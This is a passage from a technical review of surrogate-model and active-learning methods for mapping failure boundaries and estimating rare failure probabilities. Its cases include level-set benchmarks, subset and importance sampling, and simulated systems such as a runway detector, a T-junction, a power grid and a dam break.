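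| Problem | Share above threshold | Best final F1 | Straddle | TRLSE | HLSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy10 | 20% | HLSE | 0.1 | 4 | 368 |
| AA33 | 20% | TRLSE | 2 | 12 | 661 |
| Mazda74 | 24% | TRLSE and HLSE tied | 10 | 24 | 600 |
| Levy100 | 20% | TRLSE | 2 | 24 | 1,128 |
| Vehicle124 | 3.3% | Straddle | 6 | 59 | 673 |
| Ackley200 | 20% | TRLSE | 19 | 992 | 1,569 |
| Trid1000 | 20% | TRLSE | 8 | 434 | out of memory |
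| Rosenbrock1000 | 20% | TRLSE | 7 | 451 | out of memory |

AA33 concerns errors of the software performance model, and Mazda74 concerns the side impact of a sport utility vehicle. Vehicle124 is another name for Mopta08. The other five are mathematical test functions. HLSE used three graphics processors, while the other methods each used one.

TRLSE clearly performed best on five problems. Its running time is modest if each test takes an hour, but it is a drawback if the simulator runs in seconds. With 200 inputs, TRLSE took over 16 hours because that experiment used 200 boxes and the program updated them one at a time.

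Ngo and colleagues also tested versions of the method that placed new boxes at random or used only the global GP. Compared with the full method, accuracy hardly changed with ten inputs but fell markedly with 100. Careful placement of new boxes therefore matters more as the number of inputs grows.

With 1,000 inputs, the plain straddle rule found almost none of the points above the threshold (recall was near zero). Ngo and colleagues attribute this to large uncertainty everywhere, which makes the acquisition values nearly constant. Longer length-scales did not fix this.

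On Rosenbrock1000, TRLSE did better than a method that finds nothing, but its F1 score was only about 0.42. Labelling every input as above the threshold, without running any tests, would score 0.33. If precision and recall were both 0.42, TRLSE would mislabel 23% of all inputs, while labelling every input as below the threshold would mislabel 20%. TRLSE had learned something about the function, but not enough for a usable map. Its scores of 0.84 on Ackley200 and 0.87 on Mazda74 are much more convincing.

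TRLSE did worse on Vehicle124 than the plain straddle rule it was supposed to improve on. This is the most worrying result for failure testing, because only 3.3% of Vehicle124's inputs lie above the threshold, which makes it the closest of the eight to a problem with rare failures.

### What accuracy at 1,000 dimensions means

The test functions have far more structure than their number of inputs suggests. The Levy function is an exact sum of terms that each depend on one input. The Rosenbrock function,

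$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d-1}\left[100(x_{i+1} - x_i^2)^2 + (1 - x_i)^2\right],$$

links neighbouring inputs, but with inputs from −5 to 10, as in this experiment, about 99% of its variance comes from the separate effects of single inputs. The Ackley function depends on its inputs only through two averages, and one of them, the average of the squares, accounts for about 97% of the variance. Trid is a quadratic polynomial.

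When a function is a sum of single-input terms, a tester has to learn 1,000 curves instead of one surface in 1,000 dimensions, so the number of tests can grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. TRLSE doesn't use this structure explicitly, but a smooth GP can pick up the broad trends it produces. None of these functions has an isolated failure that occurs only when several inputs take particular values together.

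They also have no jumps, so they don't test the weakness of GPs that Betti and colleagues warn about. The practical problems test it only partly. For instance, the scores for Mazda74 came from a program that approximates the crash simulation, and such approximations tend to be smoother than the simulation.

The way Ngo and colleagues measure accuracy also limits the conclusions. They classify 100,000 random inputs and compare the labels with the true scores. The sample gives a precise F1 score, which barely changed when they used 100 million inputs on three of the problems. But such a sample can miss a rare failure region completely, as a pool of candidates can. Even if a few points fell inside one, mislabelling them would hardly affect the score.

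Random points in many dimensions are also very alike. If 1,000 inputs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their average has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.009, so the sample almost certainly contains no point whose average exceeds 0.55. A map could be wrong for every such point without losing accuracy in the experiment. This is harmless if the inputs also vary independently in operation, because the system will almost never meet such points, but not if heat, wear or bad weather pushes many inputs in the same direction at once.

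With few inputs, one can check the boundary itself. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) divides the space into a fine grid, finds every cell that the true level set crosses, and counts how many of those cells the estimated level set covers. This would expose a missing piece of boundary no matter how little volume it encloses. The paper reports this measure only for up to four inputs. With 1,000 inputs, even two cells per axis would give about $10^{301}$ cells.

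## Estimating how often failures occur

To estimate how often a system fails, a tester doesn't need a complete map of the failure boundary, and the number of inputs then matters far less. The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo sampling, draws $N$ inputs from the operating conditions, runs the system at each one and divides the number of failures by $N$. If $P$ is the true failure probability, the estimate has variance $P(1-P)/N$. Its standard deviation is therefore a fraction $\delta$ of $P$ when

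$$N = \frac{1-P}{P\,\delta^2}.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of inputs, the smoothness of the score, or the shape of the boundary. For a failure probability of one in 10,000 and a relative error of 10%, it gives the earlier figure of about a million tests, whether the system has two inputs or 20,000. By comparison, the worst-case bound for mapping a boundary with 20 inputs was on the order of $10^{20}$ tests.

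The number of tests needed rises steeply as the failure probability $P$ falls. At the same relative error, estimating a probability of 1% takes 9,900 tests, while estimating one in a million takes 100 million. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (Sorokin and Rao, 2023) gives the example of a simulation that takes ten minutes and fails once in 1,000 runs. Estimating that probability by plain sampling would take one computer about two years.

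Faster methods reduce the factor $1/P$ by using information about where the failures are. That information is harder to get when there are many inputs, so the number of inputs can matter again.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the tests from a different density $q(x)$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change with weights:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \geq h\}.$$

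The average is correct for any $q$ that covers the whole failure region. The best $q$ would be the operating density restricted to the failing inputs. It would give the exact answer from a single test, but constructing it requires already knowing the failure region and its probability.

In the earlier linear example, with 100 standard normal inputs and a failure probability of 0.00135, plain sampling needs about 74,000 tests for a relative error of 10%. Suppose the tester knows the direction along which the score varies and shifts the sampling density by 3 units along it, to the failure boundary. Half of the tests then fail, and about 340 tests give the same relative error.

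Most of this gain disappears if the direction is inaccurate. With the direction that partial least squares finds from 500 random tests, the same shift takes about 2,000 tests. With the worse direction from 100 random tests, it takes about 67,000, hardly fewer than plain sampling, because a few failing inputs have very large weights and dominate the average. A smaller shift of 1.5 units along the worse direction takes about 13,000 tests.

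Small errors in many inputs also compound. Suppose the direction is exactly right, but the sampling density is 20% too wide in each of the 99 other directions. Each error alone would raise the variance by about 5%, but together they raise the number of tests needed from 340 to 56,000.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tests the method needs as failures become rarer. It builds on a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number is roughly $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the distribution of the failing inputs. For plain sampling, $e^D$ is exactly $1/P$. For a flat boundary and the best possible Gaussian $q$, $D$ approaches 0.42 as failures become rarer, so the number of tests stops growing. However, $D$ grows without limit if the estimated direction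 stays at a fixed angle to the true one. Whether boundaries of other shapes allow a similar gain is an open question.

In the linear example, the best Gaussian by this measure also gives an estimate with infinite variance. The Gaussian's own variance along the important direction is only 0.07, so it almost never produces inputs far beyond the boundary, and those inputs have enormous weights. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough tests for both methods to work. The shifted density in the example avoids the infinite variance because it keeps its original width.

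### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains the idea with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but each additional head has a probability of one half. In the same way, the method breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events:

1. Draw $n$ inputs from the operating conditions and run the system at each.
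2. Set an intermediate threshold that the highest 10% of the scores exceed.
3. Starting from the inputs above this threshold, take small random steps, and reject any step to a score below it. Continue until there are again $n$ inputs, distributed like the operating conditions above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the intermediate threshold reaches $h$, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

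For a failure probability of one in a million, subset simulation takes six stages that each keep 10% of the samples. The relative variances of the stages add up, so if the tests were independent, a relative error of 10% would require 5,400 tests per stage, or 32,400 in total. Successive steps are correlated, which raises the number. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) estimates that subset simulation is about 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at this probability, which corresponds to about 125,000 tests for the same error.

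The method's convergence rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs, according to *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021). But the method relies on high scores leading towards failures. If low scores surround a failure region, the early stages discard the inputs near it and the later stages may never return there. Too few tests per stage can also make the estimate very inaccurate, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025).

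### Counting failures with a surrogate

Even 125,000 tests are too many for most slow simulators. A surrogate can classify millions of random inputs quickly, so the tester can run any of these sampling methods on the surrogate and use the real system only to generate training data.

The sampling error then becomes negligible, leaving the surrogate's error. This equals the probability of false alarms minus the probability of missed failures, so the two partly cancel. Predicting the score near the boundary usually takes more real tests as the number of inputs grows, but the surrogate only has to be accurate near the part of the boundary that the system is likely to encounter.

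Suppose a system has two independent standard normal inputs and fails when the first exceeds 3 or the second exceeds 6. A surrogate that captures the first condition exactly but misses the second still gives the failure probability to within one part in a million. However, it mislabels about 9% of the area of the square in which both inputs run from −8 to 8.

The sampling method can also supply candidates for the real tests. Moustapha and colleagues choose from the inputs it generated in its latest run on the surrogate, whereas AK-MCS uses a fixed pool. With subset simulation, many of these generated inputs lie near the boundary or beyond it, even if failures are very rare.

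Alternatively, the tester can fit an importance sampling density to the failures the surrogate predicts, then estimate the failure rate by running the real system on inputs drawn from that density. Errors in the surrogate do not bias this estimate as long as the density covers every failure region, but the estimate does not use the results of the tests that trained the surrogate.

### A benchmark of 39 strategies

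The largest comparison of such combinations is still the one Moustapha and colleagues posted in 2021. They compared all 36 combinations of two surrogates, three sampling methods, two acquisition functions and three stopping rules, plus three strategies that used a surrogate made only of polynomials.

They ran all 39 strategies on 20 problems with 2 to 100 inputs and failure probabilities between 3% and about one in eight million. They ran each strategy 15 times on each problem, except the one with 100 inputs, where they ran it ten times, for a total of more than 11,000 analyses. On a problem with $M$ inputs, each strategy started with $2M$ tests, with a minimum of ten, and could add at most $100 + 10M$. The limit was 130 tests in total with two inputs and 1,300 with 100.

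The first surrogate was ordinary Kriging, a GP whose prior mean is an unknown constant. The second, PC-Kriging, replaces this constant with a sum of polynomials called a polynomial chaos expansion. The polynomials capture the overall trend, and the GP models what remains. The third used the polynomials alone. Because it has no built-in measure of uncertainty, the team refitted it to random resamples of the tests and chose new tests where the refitted versions disagreed.

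The table shows how the parts performed on problems with 20 or more inputs compared with smaller ones.

| Part | Option | Change with 20 or more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Ordinary Kriging | Markedly worse |
| | PC-Kriging | Little change |
| | Polynomials alone | Better relative to the others |
| Sampling method | Plain Monte Carlo | Little change |
| | Subset simulation | Slightly worse |
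| | Importance sampling | Worse |
| Acquisition function | $U$ | Little change |
| | Expected feasibility | Considerably worse |

The result for the surrogates fits how a GP behaves with many inputs. Far from every test, ordinary Kriging predicts little more than a constant, while PC-Kriging can still follow a trend. The comparison predates the recent work on length-scales, so a better choice of prior might narrow the gap. Expected feasibility probably performed poorly because it favours exploration, and with many inputs some regions nearly always remain unexplored.

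Stopping rules based on the GP's uncertainty also worked poorly with many inputs, because the uncertainty hardly shrank with more tests. Rules that ended testing once the estimate stabilized used fewer tests but sometimes stopped too early.

No strategy won on every problem. The most reliably accurate combination used PC-Kriging, subset simulation, the learning function $U$, and a stopping rule that required both low uncertainty and a stable estimate. For 20 to 100 inputs, Moustapha and colleagues recommend polynomials alone, again with subset simulation. Sampling the real system without a surrogate always ranked last by number of tests.

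They also entered the most reliable combination in a blind challenge organised by TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Nine research groups could send inputs to a server and receive scores without seeing the functions. The combination was both the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of 27 problems. This is good evidence that it works on unfamiliar functions, although 11 of the 20 benchmark problems came from TNO's collection.

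Moustapha and colleagues conclude that the surrogates were never the main cause when a method broke down completely. To check this, they ran the three sampling methods on the true functions, with up to ten million samples for plain Monte Carlo and subset simulation and 10,000 for importance sampling. Plain Monte Carlo broke down on three problems where ten million samples contain only about three to eight failures. Importance sampling broke down on four, including one with four separate failure regions, because it sampled around a single most probable failure point. Since these runs used the true functions, even a perfect surrogate would not have prevented the breakdowns. The surrogate still affects accuracy, however, as the poor results of ordinary Kriging show.

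### What the benchmark leaves open

Only five of the benchmark's 20 problems have 20 or more inputs: one each with 20, 21 and 100, and two with 40. All five are formulas. The only two engineering simulations, both of a transmission tower, have 9 and 11 inputs. None of the five larger problems has a failure probability below one in 5,000, so the benchmark doesn't test the combination of many inputs and very rare failures.

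The accuracy measure also understates errors in the failure probability $P$. Moustapha and colleagues calculate errors in the reliability index $\beta = -\Phi^{-1}(P)$, which changes slowly as failures become rarer. When they ranked strategies by the number of tests, they accepted errors of up to 5%. At an index of 3.5, where about one input in 4,300 fails, a 5% error roughly doubles or halves the estimated failure probability. Even a 1% error changes the probability by about 14%.

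The benchmark also scores only the estimated failure probability, so it doesn't directly test how well a strategy maps where failures occur. A strategy could rank first even if its surrogate is wrong about every condition the system is unlikely to encounter.

More recent comparisons are smaller. *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) splits the score into terms that each depend on only a few inputs. On one problem, the estimated failure probability stayed at zero until the surrogate had 65 tests in the ten-input version and 245 in the 30-input version. It then approached the correct values, about 0.009 and 0.0005 respectively. A stopping rule that checks only whether the estimate is stable would have ended the search while the estimate was still zero.

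*Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) cites a comparison by Su and colleagues (2025) in which active learning was not systematically better than evenly spread tests across 16 problems. Those problems involved estimating the whole distribution of a score, which depends mostly on ordinary inputs. Rare failures depend on a small part of the input space, so there is more to gain from choosing tests carefully.

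### When to stop refining the boundary

Even when active learning helps, it may stop improving the estimate before all the tests have been run. Booth and Renganathan tracked the GP's estimate of the failure probability over 150 tests of their function with four failure regions. The last 50 tests, which were near the boundary, barely improved the estimate.

Their two-stage design uses the remaining tests differently. It first draws a large fixed set of $M$ inputs from the operating conditions. After every ten tests, the surrogate classifies the whole set and computes the share of failures $\hat{P}$. The first stage ends when two successive changes in $\hat{P}$ are both smaller than

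$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{P}(1-\hat{P})}{M}},$$

the error that plain sampling would have even with the true scores. The design also requires at least ten observed failures by then, which protects it from stopping at a stable estimate of zero.

In the second stage, the tester runs the system at the inputs in the set with the most uncertain classifications, which are the ones $U$ would select. The final estimate uses the true results for these inputs and the surrogate's predictions for the rest. This stage only corrects labels and does not explore.

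Booth and Renganathan compared the design with two alternatives on four functions with two to six inputs, failure probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.0004, and 150 to 600 tests. The design did better than the first alternative, spending every test on the boundary, on three of the functions and about equally well on the one with two inputs. The second alternative, importance sampling based on the surrogate, gave a roughly correct median estimate but varied most between runs, because with only a few hundred tests, too few were left to average out the importance weights.

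The team also tried training the surrogate only on inputs from the operating conditions, but couldn't get reasonable results. Almost all of the first tests were in ordinary conditions, and the surrogate's fit started out poor and stayed poor. Tests in unlikely conditions can therefore improve the estimate, even though those conditions contribute almost nothing to the failure probability.

The practical example was a wing section with seven inputs and a simulation that takes about 30 minutes. The first stage used 180 of the 500 tests in one run and 160 in the other. The estimated failure probabilities were 0.000337 and 0.000343. Plain sampling would need about 290,000 simulations, or 17 years of computing, for a relative error of 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but both runs used the same kind of surrogate and could have missed the same failure region.

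The second stage would probably help less with many more inputs. If a surrogate is unsure about 20,000 of a million inputs, 300 tests can settle only 1.5% of them directly. Classifying the large set also takes time, with a million predictions for the wing section taking just over ten minutes on ten processors. Each estimate of a one-in-a-million failure probability needs about 100 million predictions, which would take 17 hours at that speed.

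The design also assumes that a single test shows whether an input fails, which is not true of systems where the same input can pass one test and fail the next. *AL-SPCE* (2025) extends active learning to these systems by using a polynomial surrogate that models the randomness of the outcome.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Most methods that count failures with a surrogate return a single number. Sorokin and Rao derive an interval around it from the GP's own uncertainty. At each input, the GP gives a probability that its label is wrong. Averaging these over the operating conditions gives $e$, the expected probability of misclassified inputs. The error in the failure probability can't exceed the total probability of the misclassified inputs, so on average it is at most $e$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its average with a probability of at most 5%. Under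 the GP model, the true failure probability therefore lies within

$$\hat{P} \pm \frac{e}{0.05}$$

with a probability of at least 95%.

For an estimate of one in 10,000, keeping the interval within 10% on either side requires an $e$ of 0.0000005, or half a percent of the estimate. The interval is wide partly because Markov's inequality uses only the average, and partly because the argument adds missed failures and false alarms together when they would actually offset each other. On five test functions with one to six inputs, the intervals always contained the true value, and the actual error was usually at most a tenth of what the interval allowed. Failures in these tests were fairly common, with probabilities from 0.7% to 50%, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures.

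The interval's accuracy also depends on the GP. Sorokin and Rao caution that their results depend strongly on the kernel and the prior mean. In the earlier example, a second combination of inputs causes nearly all the failures. If none of the tests used to fit the GP showed that combination's effect, the GP could give a narrow interval around an estimate 70 times too low.

Random tests of the real system give an upper limit on the failure probability that doesn't depend on a choice of kernel. If $N$ inputs drawn at random from the operating conditions all pass, the failure probability is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, so ruling out a probability above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. Testing only the inputs that the surrogate labels safe saves almost no tests, because nearly all inputs get that label when failures are rare.

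## Aircraft, vehicles and power grids in simulation

In the textbook problem, every test returns a number that varies smoothly with the inputs. Simulators of aircraft, cars and power grids often break one of these conditions. A runway detector returns only a detection or a miss. A simulated driver may crash in one run and not in another that starts from the same conditions. Some scores change abruptly as the inputs vary, and others are undefined in some runs, such as the smallest gap between two cars at a junction when one of them never pulls out. Researchers have adapted surrogates to all of these cases, mostly on problems with two to four inputs.

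### Learning from passes and failures

A GP can predict any number, but a chance of failure has to lie between 0 and 1. The usual solution is to let the GP model a hidden score $g(x)$ and convert it with the normal distribution function:

$$\Pr(\text{failure at } x) = \Phi(g(x)).$$

A hidden score of zero means a 50% chance of failure, and a large positive score means almost certain failure. If the GP predicts the hidden score with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the predicted chance of failure is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. Greater uncertainty moves this prediction closer to 50%. For example, when $\mu$ is 1, the predicted chance is 84% if $\sigma$ is 0 and 76% if $\sigma$ is 1.

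A label shows only which values of the hidden score are more plausible, so the exact GP formulas no longer apply, and software approximates the true posterior with a Gaussian. Moss and colleagues avoid this approximation by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with numbers slightly inside that range, such as 0.01 and 0.99, converting these to log-odds of −4.6 and 4.6, and fitting an ordinary GP to the results. The formulas stay exact, but a narrow failure gets the same value as a severe one.

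The braking example shows how much more information a score gives than a label. Stopping distances measured at 20 and 30 m/s give an estimated threshold of 22.7 m/s, which is within 0.3 m/s of the true value. With only the labels for those tests, a pass and a failure, we know just that the threshold is between the two speeds, and bisection would need about four more tests to guarantee the same accuracy. A label can give at most 0.69 nats of information, while a score with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 gives 2.31 nats where the GP's standard deviation is 1.

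Labels are even less informative when outcomes are random. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) studies experiments on human vision in which a person says which side of an image contains a faint pattern. Someone who sees nothing still guesses right half the time, so the chance of a correct answer runs from 0.5 to 1, and the boundary is where it equals 0.75. A single answer at the boundary has a standard deviation of 0.43, nearly as large as the whole range. Measuring the chance at one input to within 0.05 takes about 75 repeated tests.

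This noise changes which acquisition functions work. Letham and colleagues found that the straddle rule was among the best they tried on a problem with two inputs, but did worse than spreading the tests evenly on one with eight. The rule keeps returning to the edges of the input space because a few tests with such noisy answers barely reduce the GP's uncertainty there. Look-ahead rules that consider the whole map did best with many inputs. They are practical because a label has only two possible values, and Letham and colleagues derived a formula, exact given the approximate GP, for how each value would change the map. Choosing a test generally took less than a second.

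### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian safety validation to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the failure probability, all from the same tests. In each round $t$, it runs three tests, each chosen by a different rule. The rules use the predicted chance of failure $\hat f(x)$, the GP's standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the density $p(x)$ of the operating conditions and a constant $\alpha$.

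- Uncertainty exploration tests the input with the largest $\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$.
- Boundary refinement tests the input with the largest $\big[\hat f(x)(1-\hat f(x)) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)\big]\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ peaks where the predicted chance of failure is one half.
- Failure region sampling draws an input at random from the operating conditions, restricted to inputs where $\hat f(x) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)$ is at least one half.

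The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ concentrates early tests on likely conditions and spreads later ones across the whole space. If one input is a million times as likely as another and $\alpha = 1$, the likelier input has a million times the weight in round 1 but only about four times the weight in round 10.

The team tried the method on three two-input test functions. One has a failure region shaped like the runway detector's, another has two separate square regions, and the third has three separate rounded ones. For comparison, they fitted the same GP to tests from four designs that choose tests without using earlier results: Latin hypercube sampling, a Sobol sequence (an evenly spread series of points), a grid and uniform random sampling. The table gives the relative error of the estimated failure probability after 999 tests.

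| Failure region | Four fixed designs | Bayesian safety validation | Share of its tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the runway detector's | 26% to 58% | 0.7% | 59% |
| Two squares | 17% to 27% | 0.7% | 48% |
| Three rounded regions | 0.3% to 10% | 0.1% | 46% |

The estimates settled within 1,000 tests on all three functions and after roughly 100 on two of them. Plain Monte Carlo sampling produced no estimate for the runway-like function within a budget of 252,500 tests. These are large gains, but the baselines included no other active learning method for finding boundaries, such as AK-MCS or the straddle rule, so the results support choosing tests adaptively more than they support these three rules in particular.

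Another experiment on the two squares, with 90 tests per run, compared the rules alone and in combination. Boundary refinement alone was off by 94%, because it can concentrate its tests on one failure region and miss the other. All three rules together were off by 3.6%. Exploration alone was off by 4.4%, less than any pair of rules, and classified the input space as accurately as all three. With two inputs, 90 well-spread tests cover the space quite well. The other two rules mostly helped to find failures. With all three rules, 30% of the tests failed, compared with 4% for exploration alone, and the most likely failure found was about eight times as likely as the one found by exploration alone.

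For a system with random outcomes, the method estimates the failure probability from the labels themselves, weighted as in importance sampling. In the example, a simulated agent has to find a lit area to work out where it is and then stop near the origin. The only input is the agent's starting position. One kind of failure, in which the agent never stops, had a probability of about 0.04%. It occurred in about 9% of the method's tests and 0.04% of random tests.

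The practical case was the neural network that detects runways in camera images. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered each image from two inputs, the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). Of 999 tests, 571 were failures, whereas random sampling would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and settled after just over 400 tests. The true value is unknown. Random sampling would need about 17,000 images to measure it to within 10%, which might be feasible with a simulator that renders images quickly.

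Moss and colleagues reported in 2023 that the method was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration, alongside the traditional procedures for aviation software. They stress that the estimated failure probability depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. They modelled the approach angle as normally distributed, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the detector failed only above 4.5 degrees, for example, the failure probability would be 0.00135. Raising the standard deviation to 0.6 degrees would make it 0.0062, more than four times as high, even if the detector and its failure boundary stayed the same.

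### Scores that are sometimes undefined

A car waits at a T-junction while another approaches on the main road. A natural safety score is the smallest distance between them after the first car joins the road. If the first car does not join, this score is undefined, even though nothing has gone wrong.

Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022), in *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, use two GPs to handle a score that doesn't exist for every test. One is trained on labels to predict whether the score exists, and the other is trained on the tests that have a score to predict its value. The predicted chance of failure is the chance that the score exists times the chance that it is on the failing side of the threshold. The rest of the procedure follows AK-MCS, with a stopping rule based on the largest predicted chance of misclassification.

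A simpler method fills the gaps with a constant safe score and fits one GP, but this creates an artificial jump at the edge of every gap. On a test function with one input, this method stopped after about 20 tests and estimated a failure probability of 0.019, about half the true value of 0.037. The function has two failing intervals of nearly equal width, and the method's F1 score of 0.66 is what finding only one of them would give. The two-part model recovered the whole failure region.

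The T-junction example had two inputs, the starting position and speed of the approaching car. A failure occurs when that car is fast and starts beyond the range of the other car's sensors. The two-part model stopped after 81 tests on average and estimated the failure probability at 0.038, matching the true value, with a spread of 5% between runs. Random sampling would need about 10,000 tests for that precision. When the gaps were filled in, the GP needed a very short length-scale to fit the jumps, so its predictions stayed uncertain everywhere and it had not stopped when the search reached its cap of 150 added tests. A GP trained only on failure labels became accurate but did not stop either. Each test took little computing time, though, because the simulator was a formula for two points moving along a line.

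Ryu and Wei (2022), in *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method*, use a support vector machine to learn the boundary from the labels and a Gaussian process to estimate uncertainty. A support vector machine is a classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. Each new test must be close to the current boundary and in an area where the Gaussian process's uncertainty is high. On a path planner for automated driving, this method gave considerably more accurate boundaries than Monte Carlo or Latin hypercube sampling.

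### Diagnosing faults in a power system

NASA's SYSAI framework replaces the single GP with an ensemble of trees. Each tree divides the input space into cells and fits a simple model in each, so a change in one area doesn't affect the fit elsewhere. He and Schumann's *SYSAI for System Health Management* tests a fault detector that monitors a simulated aerospace power supply with batteries, relays and inverters. The aim is to find the conditions under which the detector raises an alarm, misses a fault or can't tell two faults apart.

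In one example, one of two batteries disconnects ten seconds into the run, leaving the other to carry the whole load. The two inputs are the initial battery voltage and the delay before the system switches off some of its loads. SYSAI concentrated its tests along a curved boundary, which showed that switching off those loads within ten seconds substantially affects whether the low-voltage alarm goes off. A second example adds the amount of load removed as a third input.

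He and Schumann present the framework as an efficient way to explore high-dimensional spaces, and they note that a system with five valves that can stick already has five inputs. Their examples have only two and three inputs, and they give no test counts or error measures. The examples show that the tests gather near the boundary, but not how accurate the resulting map is or how well the method would work with more inputs.

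### Boundaries at a jump

One way to deal with jumps is to give up on a surrogate altogether. The EDGE algorithm of Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D black box Classifier Functions*, uses only labels and works for systems with two inputs:

1. Find one passing and one failing input, and bisect the line between them until the two are less than a distance $\epsilon$ apart.
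2. Draw a circle of radius $\epsilon$ around each of the two points. The circles cross on either side of the line joining the points.
3. Test the crossing that lies ahead. If it passes, it replaces the passing point, and otherwise it replaces the failing one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the walk returns to its start. Wherever the boundary leaves the input space, follow the edge until the boundary comes back in.

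If a passing point and a failing point are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the boundary lies between them, so every point of the walk along the boundary is within $\epsilon$ of it. This guarantee requires no kernel and holds even at discontinuities.

Goutham and colleagues applied EDGE to a model of a power grid with five nodes. They replaced two generators with renewable sources, one producing 0 to 10 megawatts and the other 0 to 7, and used EDGE to find which combinations of output the grid can accommodate. Tracing the boundary took 282 tests with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 megawatts and 2,866 with $\epsilon$ at 0.01, whereas evenly spaced test points would require about 7,000 and 700,000. On three mathematical test functions, EDGE traced the boundary several times more accurately than a support vector machine with the same number of tests. They did not compare EDGE with a GP.

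The guarantee requires more tests than necessary when the boundary is simple. The power grid model is linear, so its boundary is a polygon, and a method that used the straight sides could have needed far fewer than 2,866 tests. The walk also returns to its start without detecting any separate failure region. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface, so following it in a single direction no longer covers all of it. Covering a flat surface of 10 by 10 megawatts at a spacing of 0.1 megawatts would take on the order of 10,000 tests.

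Betti and colleagues also learn from labels, but with a support vector machine, which can handle more inputs. Its output $s(x)$ is zero on the estimated boundary and grows in magnitude away from it. They propose new tests using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which here simulates balls rolling through a landscape of height $s(x)^2$, where the estimated boundary is the floor of a valley. The slope pushes a ball back when it climbs the sides but doesn't slow it along the floor, so the balls travel far along the boundary. The algorithm then selects a well-spread batch of the points they visit to run on the real simulator. Generating the proposals took about a minute in total for a run of 200 tests, on problems with up to ten inputs.

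Spreading out the tests matters even with two inputs. When the boundary was strongly curved, always testing closest to its current estimate left larger gaps than random testing, because the tests clustered and missed whole stretches of the boundary. The rolling-ball method's advantage over its competitors grew as Betti and colleagues increased the number of inputs from two to six.

They then compared it with the straddle rule on three simulators with jumps or very steep changes. In the first, a disk rolls over terrain with two dips, and the task is to predict which dip it stops in. The inputs are its starting speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. The GP did well at first, but unlike the methods based on labels, it never reached an F1 score of 0.97 in 200 runs of up to 250 tests each. On a model of a genetic switch with four inputs, the GP never reached 0.95, while the new method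 sometimes reached 0.99. A dam-break simulation, also with four inputs, gave the same ranking after 200 tests.

Labels led to better maps than scores, even though they contain less information. The disk always comes to rest in one of a few places, so its exact position adds little to the label. A GP fitted to the scores also has to fit the jump between these places, and a single jump can distort its length-scale across the whole space, as it did at the T-junction. The same distortion occurred here even though the GPs used a rougher kernel with a tuned smoothness. Betti and colleagues expect a GP to be more efficient when the score is smooth. They acknowledge that their method refines a boundary that the initial tests have already found, and may not discover a separate one.

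### Who chooses the inputs

The table lists the simulated systems for which the studies give both the number of inputs and the number of tests.

| Study | System | Inputs varied | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss and colleagues | Runway detector | 2 | 999 |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Car at a T-junction | 2 | 81 on average |
| Goutham and colleagues | Power grid | 2 | 282 or 2,866 |
| Betti and colleagues | Rolling disk | 3 | up to 250 |
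| Betti and colleagues | Genetic switch | 4 | up to 250 |
| Betti and colleagues | Dam break | 4 | up to 200 |

All of these systems have more than four inputs that could vary. An image of a runway has many thousands of pixels, and the detector's success may depend on the weather, the time of day, the aircraft's roll angle and the airport, which Moss and colleagues name as inputs that a larger study could add. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing a few inputs to vary and fixing the rest, which amounts to choosing an embedding before running any tests.

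The resulting boundary is a slice through a larger one. If a tester fixes the friction in the braking example at 0.7 and varies only the speed, a perfect map shows that the car is safe below 23.0 m/s. On a road with friction 0.2, the car fails at 13.1 m/s and above. More tests at friction 0.7 would not reveal this, and neither would the surrogate's uncertainty, which covers only the inputs included in the surrogate.

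Choosing the inputs by hand has advantages. Engineers often know which conditions matter, and a pilot or regulator can use a boundary expressed in terms of approach angle and distance. Having few inputs also makes the failure probability easier to compute. Moss and colleagues estimate it by evaluating their surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points, which takes 250,000 predictions. The same spacing with ten inputs would take about $10^{27}$ predictions, so they would have to switch to random sampling.

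### From the simulator to the real system

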